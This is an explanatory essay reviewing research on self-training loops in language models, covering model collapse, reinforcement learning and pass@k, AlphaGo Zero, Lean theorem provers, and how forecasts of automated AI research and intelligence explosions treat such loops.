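A simple example shows how keeping real data helps. Suppose a model estimates an average from 100 real measurements, and each later generation draws 100 new numbers around the previous estimate. If every generation discards the older data, the expected squared error after 20 generations is 20 times as large as after the first. If every generation instead keeps all the earlier data, including the real measurements, the twentieth batch moves the estimate only a twentieth as far as it would if the older data were discarded, and the expected squared error never exceeds 1.65 times its first value.

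A verifier can also prevent collapse if most of the answers it keeps are right, as Feng and colleagues' threshold implies. But Yi and colleagues found that the verifier's own bias remains.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The sharpening argument applies to models that judge their own outputs. But a program that has the correct answers supplies new information, so repeated training with one could in principle teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

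*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on true answers or program tests. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32B base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training questions solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

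When k is large, a model can get questions right by guessing. Answers to AIME questions are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would solve about 64% of them. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest questions. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such questions from GSM8K and to five of six from AIME. These samples are small, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and a guessed program rarely passes a set of tests.

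Wrong answers can't be the only cause of the fall in pass@k, because using true answers prevented it in the fine-tuning experiment by Song and colleagues but not in this reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that the model's rare successes often don't appear in training. The training compared eight answers to each question and rewarded those that scored above the group's average. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, all eight answers fail in 92% of groups. Every answer's score then equals the average, so the question contributes nothing, while updates from other questions keep changing the weights.

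*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares the single-attempt scores of 20 published models with those of the reasoning models they started from. It splits each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part subtracts the reverse case so that luck cancels out. This third part never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems, while finishing accounted for 82% of the change when the token limit was tight. The small third part is more convincing because failing eight attempts is a lenient test of what a model can't solve. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up after more sampling or a reading of the solutions.

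Longer training has produced the best counterexamples. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on invented rewriting rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The task was to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On hard problems, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs shortcuts that combine several rules. Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

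Fine-tuning on filtered answers to the same questions improved the model faster than reinforcement learning at first, but then plateaued while reinforcement learning kept improving it. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's use of failed answers. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. Reinforcement learning also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so the model becomes less likely to produce steps that are common in failures. Some plateaus may therefore come from the training method rather than a limit of the model.

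The token limit created the difficulty here, so part of this gain would probably count as finishing under Yang's method. But the shortcuts were new, because the first stage of training had included only single rules. The paper reports a similar result for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

Other reports of new abilities are less conclusive. In *KARL* (2026), three rounds of training improved a search agent at every number of attempts tested, but the comparison with the base model stopped at 16 attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that solved three AIME 2025 problems that its base model missed in 4,096 attempts. That many random guesses would find almost any AIME answer, so it matters how often the trained model was right. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found mixed evidence. Restarting a run that seemed to have levelled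 off and training for 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even with a scorer that ignored formatting. But in a separate test on GSM8K, the base model could already solve all 29 newly solved problems within 64 attempts.

Whether training ever samples a success explains much of the disagreement. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned all 10 physical mechanisms on which more than 10% of its original answers were right, but only 6 of the 32 on which fewer than 0.5% were right. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar threshold in a simulated world, where the expected number of groups containing a success determined whether the agent learned a new action. According to the theory in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), a model that does no better than random guessing on a question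 may need exponentially many steps to learn to answer it.

A few solutions from a stronger teacher can supply the first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds, each time giving the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond its limit and then applying reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Similarly, Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. Without a stronger teacher, the first successes have to come from somewhere else, such as easier versions of the same problem.

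## Loops that keep improving: Go, formal proof and graded difficulty

Some loops have kept improving for dozens of rounds without a stronger teacher. The best-known examples are a Go program, systems that write computer-checked proofs, and small models that practise on steadily harder puzzles. They suggest the hypothesis that gains compound only if the loop has a reliable check, a supply of new problems that the model can solve but hasn't solved yet, and a way to find better answers than the model's first attempt. Stalled loops usually lack at least one of these. R-Zero had new questions but no reliable check, and the models in Song and colleagues' experiments graded their own answers to the same questions every round.

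### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started with random weights and the rules of the game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value that predicts who will win. Before each move, a search explores about 1,600 possible continuations. It favours moves with a high probability, moves it has rarely tried, and moves that have led to good positions so far. The program then picks its move according to how often the search tried each one.

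Those visits also become the training target. Let π be the share of visits each move received, and let z be 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The network's weights θ change so as to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ · log pₐ + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, the second moves its probabilities towards the share of visits each move received in the search, and the third keeps the weights small. Suppose the network gives move A 60% and move B 40%, but the search visits A 400 times and B 1,200 times. Training then pushes the network towards 25% and 75%. The next search starts out favouring B, so it can explore more of what happens after B. Researchers call this pattern expert iteration. A slow procedure finds better answers than the model gives directly, the model learns to imitate them, and the procedure starts again from the improved model.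 Strictly speaking, the teacher is the network plus the search, though Google DeepMind (2017) called the program "its own teacher".

Silver and colleagues published ratings for the final program with and without search:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
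| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. Search adds 2,130 points to the finished network, so the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program, if the scale holds over so large a gap. Training took the network alone from random play to within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search. The gains from search and training can't simply be added, because the network learned entirely from games played with search.

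In Song and colleagues' loop, the gain from selection almost vanished within two or three rounds, but in the Go loop the gap between student and teacher was still very large after 40 days. The search chooses among the network's guesses and also evaluates the positions they lead to, so a better network makes the search better too.

But a large gap doesn't guarantee further progress, because the student may be unable to close it. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same self-play games. The new design scored about 1,200 Elo points higher than the old one. Half of that gain came from a different kind of layer and half from merging two networks into one. With the older design, the loop might have levelled off at a much lower strength.

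AlphaGo Zero's gains also slowed, so its improvement was sustained but not compounding in the strict sense. In the first run, it passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. The second run used a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and finished about 1,450 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee.

Go meets the other two conditions almost automatically. The rules determine the winner of every finished game, and an opponent that improves at the same rate keeps the games difficult but winnable.

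### The same proof checker with different problems

Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The checker is therefore about as reliable as the rules of Go. But theorem proving has no opponent that gets stronger, so the problems must come from somewhere else.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 CPU-days to run expert iteration on Lean Workbook, a large set of competition-style statements translated from ordinary language. In each round, the model tried to prove the statements and then trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that this process proved 13.2% of the statements and that 98.5% of the compute went into failed attempts.

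Dong and Ma kept the checker and changed the supply of problems. Their model also writes conjectures, each related to a theorem it is shown with its proof, and then tries to prove each one 32 times. For example, it turned (1 + x)² ≥ 1 + x² into the more general (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ, for x between 0 and 1. Conjectures that the model proves at least once, but in at most a quarter of its attempts, become training examples for writing conjectures. Further rules favour conjectures that resemble the unproved statements and remove those that look artificially complicated.

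In a version that used another proof checker, Isabelle, the model had proved 11.4% of the statements when it wrote 2.5 million attempted proofs for the rest, of which 131 were correct. It proved at least 47% of its own conjectures. The model and the checker were the same, so the difference came from the problems. Dong and Ma also switched to ordinary expert iteration at several points during training, with the same number of proof attempts per round. The model then proved fewer statements than it did when training continued with conjectures.

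After 48 rounds in Lean and 3.6 million conjectures, the model had proved 28.5% of the statements. The comparison with 13.2% is less direct than the one above, because Wu and colleagues used a different model. The dataset also explains some of the apparent plateau. Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were impossible to prove, for instance because the original problem had left out an assumption. They estimate that even a perfect prover would reach only 38.7% to 68.5%.

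Inventing problems also has limits. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) points out that the conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics and that the shifting mix of problems can make training unstable. To keep this instability out of their final model, Dong and Ma retrained from the original model, using the initial training data and the proofs of harder statements and conjectures found during earlier training. They also took their starting theorems from the existing dataset throughout, so the model never had to invent a whole curriculum itself.

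### Translating more problems

Lin, Tang and colleagues translated far more problems in *Goedel-Prover* (2025). They trained two models to turn ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Combined with Lean Workbook, the translations gave them 1.78 million statements. In each of eight rounds, the current prover made 16 attempts to prove each statement, and the next prover trained on one correct proof per solved statement. An existing model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, wrote the first round's proofs.

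The table shows the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. MiniF2F contains school and competition problems, ProofNet contains undergraduate ones, and NuminaTest is a held-out sample of the translated problems.

| Prover | miniF2F | ProofNet | NuminaTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the first proofs | 50.0 | 16.0 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| After round 6 | 54.1 | 15.6 | 58.8 | 42.8 |
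| After round 8 | 57.6 | 15.2 | 61.2 | 44.7 |

The average rose by 2.9 points over the first six rounds and 1.9 over the last two, with no sign of a plateau. But the researchers also added statements along the way, so it is impossible to tell how much the extra rounds alone contributed. In a separate test, they used the final prover to write all the proofs, varied only the number of statements, and found that more statements produced a better prover.

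The wording of a statement also mattered. One translation of a simple problem about an even function yielded 14 correct proofs in 16 attempts, while another translation of the same problem yielded none. Training on statements from both translators gave an average of 44.7, compared with 43.3 and 43.8 when training on statements from only one.

Lin and colleagues eventually proved 29,700 statements in the full Lean Workbook, nearly twice as many as earlier provers had. Dong and Ma's 28.5% is about 25,000 statements in a version with duplicates removed. Translated and invented problems therefore seem to keep a loop improving about equally well, although the two teams' budgets differed.

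The successor, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), trains a model on statements of graded difficulty and has it repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version of this model solved 88.1% of miniF2F in 32 attempts, or 90.4% with repairs. The model also solved 86 of the university-level competition problems in PutnamBench, where the first version had solved seven. Repairs added only 2.3 points on miniF2F, and too many other things changed between versions to credit the rest of the improvement to a single cause.

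However, a perfect checker doesn't prevent diminishing returns. *OptProver* (2026) reports that a prover for optimisation problems improved sharply in the first round of expert iteration and by less in each later round. The paper attributes this to the early rounds solving the easy and moderate problems, which leaves problems that need long proofs, where a single error invalidates the whole proof.

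### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closest to AlphaGo Zero's design. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, its network proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain, while a tree search tries the proposals in Lean. The network trains on the steps of successful proofs, mixed with a small share of human-written ones, but not on failed attempts.

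Preparing AlphaProof's training problems took more compute than the main training run. A language model turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each. This took around 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), compared with 80,000 for the main run. Mistranslated statements were still useful because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. Disproving a false statement could provide a correct training example, whereas in Dong and Ma's loop a false statement would waste attempts indefinitely.

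A scheduling program then prioritized problems at the edge of AlphaProof's ability. New problems, and those solved in only some recent attempts, got a weight of 1. A problem that stayed unsolved for eight attempts got 0.1, one solved 12 times in a row got 0.001, and a disproved one got 0, according to Hubert and colleagues' supplement. Repeated failures also raised a problem's search budget, up to 64 times its initial level.

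By the end of training, only a fraction of the statements remained undecided. The final network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with just 300 search steps. Earlier versions couldn't match that even with far more search, so the gain came from training rather than extra search.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs a second loop. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of one problem, some easier and some more general, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on them. The table gives solve rates for past IMO problems outside geometry and for held-out problems from PutnamBench:

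| Method | Average computing per problem | IMO | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The seemingly impressive results with variants took up to a thousand times as much computing as the longest search. If search had kept gaining the same number of points for every tenfold increase in computing, it would have reached about 56% and 53% at 500 TPU-days, only two or three points below the scores with training. Search may well have levelled off long before then, but showing that would require a search-only run with the same amount of computing.

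AlphaProof was much weaker in combinatorics than in other subjects. With the largest budget, it solved 20.3% of the IMO combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. Translation had the same weakness, with 33.3% of combinatorics problems translated correctly in a test, against 81.3% in algebra and 76.9% in number theory. Poor translations may have left AlphaProof with too few good practice problems, or combinatorics may simply be hard to express and prove in Lean. (All these scores date from 2025 or earlier, and AI provers have since gone well beyond competition problems.)

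### Slightly harder problems each round

The simplest example uses no search and sometimes doesn't check the model's answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained models with only 14 million parameters on correctly solved problems up to a certain size. Each round, the model answered 50,000 problems one step harder, such as sums with one more digit, and trained on its answers. The original problems and their correct answers stayed in the training set throughout.

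When the digits were written in reverse order, so that the model could add from right to left as people do, it went from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers with almost perfect accuracy, without needing a filter. It also went from copying strings of 10 digits to copying strings of more than 120, again without needing a filter.

With addition written the usual way, the same method collapsed after a few rounds because small errors build up. Suppose each round's error rate is 1.2 times the previous round's, because the model trains on those errors, plus 1 percentage point for new errors on the harder problems. After ten rounds, about 26% of the answers would be wrong. If a filter removed 90% of the errors before each round of training, the error rate would settle at about 1.1%. An imperfect filter is enough if it removes errors faster than training multiplies them.

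Lee and colleagues used two filters that work without known correct answers. The first removes answers much shorter than the longest one in the same batch, since models tend to drop digits or skip steps on longer problems. With this filter alone, a model that started with ordinary addition of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

The second filter is a vote among models trained separately from different random seeds. In multiplication, individual models got 31% of five-digit by six-digit problems right, but when at least four of five models agreed, their answer was right 93.3% of the time. By the odds formula for verifiers, the vote is about 31 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one. With both filters, the models progressed from multiplying five-digit numbers to multiplying nine-digit numbers in 31 rounds. Without a filter, accuracy on six-digit numbers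 was 13.7% after seven rounds.

In the maze task, the model had to find the route between two points in a maze without loops. Training on unfiltered answers again led to collapse. Keeping only the answers on which three models agreed extended the routes the model could find from 9 steps to about 30, the longest possible in a 30-point maze. Filtering the answers with a program that checked every move and the destination worked about as well.

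This success is surprising because majority voting worked badly in the reinforcement-learning experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that those votes came from a single model, which tends to repeat the same mistakes across its answers. Lee and colleagues trained their models separately and had them vote only on problems slightly harder than those they had already mastered. Shared mistakes were still a risk, since when the researchers deliberately added errors, patterned ones such as dropped digits did more damage than random numbers. Models also memorised their wrong answers instead of correcting them, although they tolerated more errors after 20 rounds than after five.

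These experiments also contain the clearest case of compounding. In copying and reverse addition, the number of extra digits that the model could handle beyond its training grew with every round. Lee and colleagues therefore lengthened the problems by larger amounts as the model improved, and the length it could handle grew roughly exponentially. In multiplication, the faster schedule let the model reach ten-digit numbers in 19 rounds instead of 41. However, the researchers used correct answers to decide how much they could safely lengthen the problems each round, so this version of the loop received outside information.

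### How well the three conditions hold up

Reverse addition is a counterexample to two of the conditions, since the model kept improving without any check on its answers and with only one greedy answer per problem. A loop can evidently do without a check if each step up in difficulty is so small that nearly every answer is right. The more basic requirement is a low enough error rate in the training data, and checking answers is one way to achieve it.

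*Governance Records as Supervision* (Salas, 2026) reports another possible counterexample. A 14-billion-parameter model used long reasoning to write plans for rearranging blocks, and a program confirmed that 24 of them worked. The model then trained on those plans to answer without the reasoning. Its score on 80 new problems rose from 1 to 57, and eight repetitions with different random seeds all brought large gains. But when the model chose the training plans itself, the results were not reliably worse than with the program's choices. In the first comparison, the program's choices scored 102 out of 160 and the model's scored 69. Over eight further seeds, the program's choices were clearly better in two, clearly worse in one and about the same in five.

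This is weak evidence that checks don't matter. Thirteen of the 24 problems had only one plan to choose from, so more than half of each training set was the same. The experiment also ran for only one round, and the failures Lee and colleagues reported took several rounds to develop.

The third condition largely depends on the other two. If a model proves a statement in 10% of its attempts, 16 attempts will produce at least one proof 81% of the time, and a checker will find it. At the success rate that Dong and Ma measured on the unproved statements, 16 attempts would produce a proof less than 0.1% of the time. Tree search lets a model solve a wider range of problems, but the eight rounds of *Goedel-Prover* did not need it.

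The supply of suitable problems is therefore the condition with the best support. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyses a loop in which a prover learns from theorems with known proofs and a second component proposes related theorems. The loop keeps the proposed theorems that the prover can prove often enough, so every theorem in the next round's training set also has a known proof. But the analysis assumes an infinite network of related theorems and a prover that reliably learns whatever it trains on. The long proofs in *OptProver* and AlphaGo Zero's dependence on neural network design suggest that the second assumption can fail even when plenty of problems remain.

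People also did much of the work of ordering the problems in these loops by difficulty. A longer sum is harder than a shorter one, and a program can generate as many sums as training requires. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty for most real tasks, and that their method fails when a model can't solve even slightly harder problems. This happened with multiplication until they had the model write out the intermediate steps.

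## How forecasts of automated AI research use these loops

A round of self-training might teach a theorem prover to write longer proofs, whereas a round of the wider research loop might produce a better way to train provers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes between these two loops. It sorts systems by what each one improves: its behaviour in use, the model itself through training, its evaluator, or the research process.

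Self-training and automated AI research can speed each other up. Self-training can produce a model that is better at programming and can therefore do more AI research, and that research can produce better verifiers and questions for the next round of self-training. The best-known forecast scenario explicitly describes self-training as a driver of progress, while the mathematical models mostly include it in a broader quantity such as "software".

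### Iterated distillation and amplification

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain month by month. In January 2027 the company trains its model Agent-2 almost continuously, updating it every day on data that the previous day's version generated. By March, three data centres full of Agent-2 copies produce training data and two more update the weights. Two breakthroughs then lead to Agent-3. One lets the model reason without writing its thoughts as text, and the other is iterated distillation and amplification.

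Iterated distillation and amplification is a form of expert iteration, the pattern behind AlphaGo Zero, and the scenario cites AlphaGo as its precedent. Amplification replaces the search: the model thinks for longer or uses tools or other copies of itself, and an equally intensive check keeps only the best results. Distillation then trains the model on those results. The name comes from Paul Christiano, who proposed the method as a safe way to train powerful AI. In his proposal, the amplified teacher is a person working with many copies of a model.

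According to the scenario, early versions worked on mathematics and programming because those answers are easy to check. By March 2027 the models have also become good at verifying "more subjective things", such as the quality of a piece of work, so the method improves them at many other tasks. The improvement in verification is the step that most needs evidence. R-Zero's solver chose its own labels by voting, and the labels got worse every round. The chart model's inspector was no better at catching the painter's real errors after three rounds of training.

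The scenario claims there were earlier "minor successes", but critics have objected that the paper behind this claim tested only five narrow algorithmic tasks. A defender replied that the claim is background and was never offered as evidence that models will learn to judge subjective work. If so, the passage contains no evidence for that assumption, which is the one that matters most.

In AI 2027, Agent-3 writes code better than any human and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. Bottlenecks limit the benefit of extra coding labour, and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, is hard to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce.

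The forecast estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, then allowing for the gap between test tasks and real work. That length had doubled every seven months until 2024 and every four months after that. The forecast's dates don't depend on any measured rate of self-training, and the summary of the calculation doesn't include how much a round of distillation adds or whether the next round adds as much.

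The AI 2027 team has since revised its forecast. A July 2025 note moves the median date for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later but still treats 2027 as a serious possibility. A December 2025 note corrects a graph of the capability trend and points out that Lifland's own median at publication was 2030, after he allowed for factors outside the model. Neither note mentions iterated distillation and amplification. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that a concrete scenario gives other people a place to start, whether or not they agree with it.

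### The returns parameter

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They use "software" to mean everything except hardware, including model designs, training methods, data, fine-tuning and tools. They count software as having doubled when the same hardware yields twice as much research labour, either because it can run twice as many AI researchers or because each one is better.

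Their central parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. One doubling of software therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. But the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

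If r is 1, the extra work and the extra workers cancel out, and software grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work and progress accelerates without any new hardware. Below 1, it slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
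| 1 | 2.0 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 |

Even the loop in the first row, which slows over time, gives a thirtyfold improvement in less than a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to recent progress from software and hardware combined.

Past data give a rough idea of r. In computer vision, the best-studied field, the median estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for four other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4.

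In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. For both figures, they assume that AI has already replaced every researcher at a company, that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks, and that computing power stays constant. By a rough calculation, they also give about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

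The 60% estimate depends less on acceleration than it might seem. Davidson and Houlden assume that automation immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. A year at a steady eightfold pace brings eight years of software progress. Since they credit software with half of all recent AI progress, that counts as four years of overall progress, which passes the three-year mark even if r is exactly 1. For ten years of overall progress in one year, software would have to average twenty times its earlier pace. This would take either acceleration or an initial speed-up near the top of the range.

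Progress in their model also accelerates more gently than in the formula above, because doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace of research. If doubling the AI workforce multiplies the pace by 2^p, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With their median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. The model also lowers r steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from the median value, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress starts to slow.

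Davidson and Houlden reach the 1.2 through several judgements. They start from the 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They multiply the result by 1.45 for post-training improvements such as fine-tuning, prompting and tools. They then reduce the figure because computing power for experiments would stop growing, researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware, and good ideas would become scarcer.

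Self-training would fall mostly under the factor of 1.45, which covers everything that happens after a model's main training. Without that factor, the median r would be about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden spread their probability evenly over the logarithm of r, for r between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. Dividing that range by 1.45 would lower the chance to 41%. The median forecast could therefore change from acceleration to slowdown if post-training gains stopped.

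Another assumption is that AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In later co-written work, they call the findings inconclusive.

### The time each cycle takes

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) starts from the equation that many such models share:

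dA/dt = k · Aˢ

Here A is some measure of AI capability and s sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When s is 1, growth is exponential. When s is above 1, A reaches infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. (Ord writes s as r, but Forethought uses r for a different quantity. Davidson and Houlden's median values make s 1.05 and Forethought's r 1.2, though both pass 1 at the same point.) Nobody expects a real system to become infinite, but the curve may still describe a substantial part of the rise.

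Ord objects that the equation lets every improvement feed back instantly, whereas real AI research moves in steps. Someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period. Each step improves the model by a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are.

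An old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the effect. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and the total never exceeds four years. But if building a new generation of chips always takes at least three months, the doubling time stops shrinking there, and computer speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year.

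Ord proves that a process made of such steps has a singularity only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains must add up to infinity. Growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is the normal case for such a process, though it looks like a rare exception in the continuous equations.

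Ord finds it plausible that progress will begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate while automation shortens the generation time, continue as a much faster exponential at machine speed, and then level off. As in self-training, performance may plateau where no reliable check can reward good answers. Even without a singularity, the process wouldn't necessarily be safe, since running AI research ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year.

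*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. By Ord's argument, the real process would have to depart from the simulated curve before then, once the generation time stopped shrinking.

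### When feedback sustains itself

In July 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by two of its researchers and seven other economists. According to METR, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential or fully autonomous growth. The paper instead defines self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

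Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

They estimate the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the second must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to increase research productivity by about 15%.

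Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%. They spread a fourfold speed-up reported by engineers at one company over 16 points of progress, though they think the engineers' report is too optimistic. At 9%, the product of the three elasticities is a little under 0.6. In their equations, feedback of that strength would slightly more than double the growth from outside inputs, because each gain leads to another a bit more than half its size, which leads to another in the same proportion. They expect the figure to rise, and the July note says that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

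Acceleration could also be brief or narrow. Suppose training has two stages that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, so abilities useful for improving algorithms could improve much faster than those that matter to the rest of the economy. The research loop would then resemble a self-trained model that improves only where its verifier works.

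Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from a model that includes delays. The reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics, is

R = χ · a / σ

where a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of this benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below. In the basic model, extra computing power or staff speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI is amplifying its own improvement.

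Burtsev also shows that a whole industry can pass the threshold even when no single company does. If an improvement at either of two companies generates 0.7 times as much further improvement at that company and 0.4 times as much at the other, the total is 1.1 times.

### Where self-training would enter

None of these models has a separate term for training on a model's own outputs. Davidson and Houlden write that they don't model the mechanics of synthetic data. Ord lists a model fine-tuning its own weights among the possible feedback loops but gives it no separate equation. In Cunningham and colleagues' diagrams, a more capable AI produces more training data only through the economy, by raising output or revenue that pays for the data. A self-training loop would need a direct link from capability to data. Its strength would depend on how much more useful data a better model produces and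 how much that data improves the next model, and the paper doesn't estimate either.

Where such a loop belongs in a forecast depends on how its gains change from round to round. Take three invented loops that all double software, in Forethought's sense, in the first round:

- In the halving loop, each round adds half as many doublings as the last. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 doublings, or twice the first gain.
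- In the constant loop, every round adds a full doubling.
- In the mixed loop, half of the first doubling comes from a formatting fix that works only once, a third comes from selection and halves every round, and a sixth comes from new questions and repeats in full.

| Rounds | Halving loop | Constant loop | Mixed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 3 | 3.4× | 8× | 3.0× |
| 10 | 4.0× | 1,024× | 7.1× |
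| 20 | 4.0× | about 1,000,000× | 23× |

The halving loop would mainly change a takeoff model's initial speed-up and leave its returns parameter unchanged. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, four times as much AI labour makes research about 1.5 times as fast. If the self-training gains also make later improvements harder to find, as the model assumes for all software, research becomes only 1.07 times as fast. The loop also fails Ord's condition that gains must add up to infinity, no matter how short its rounds become.

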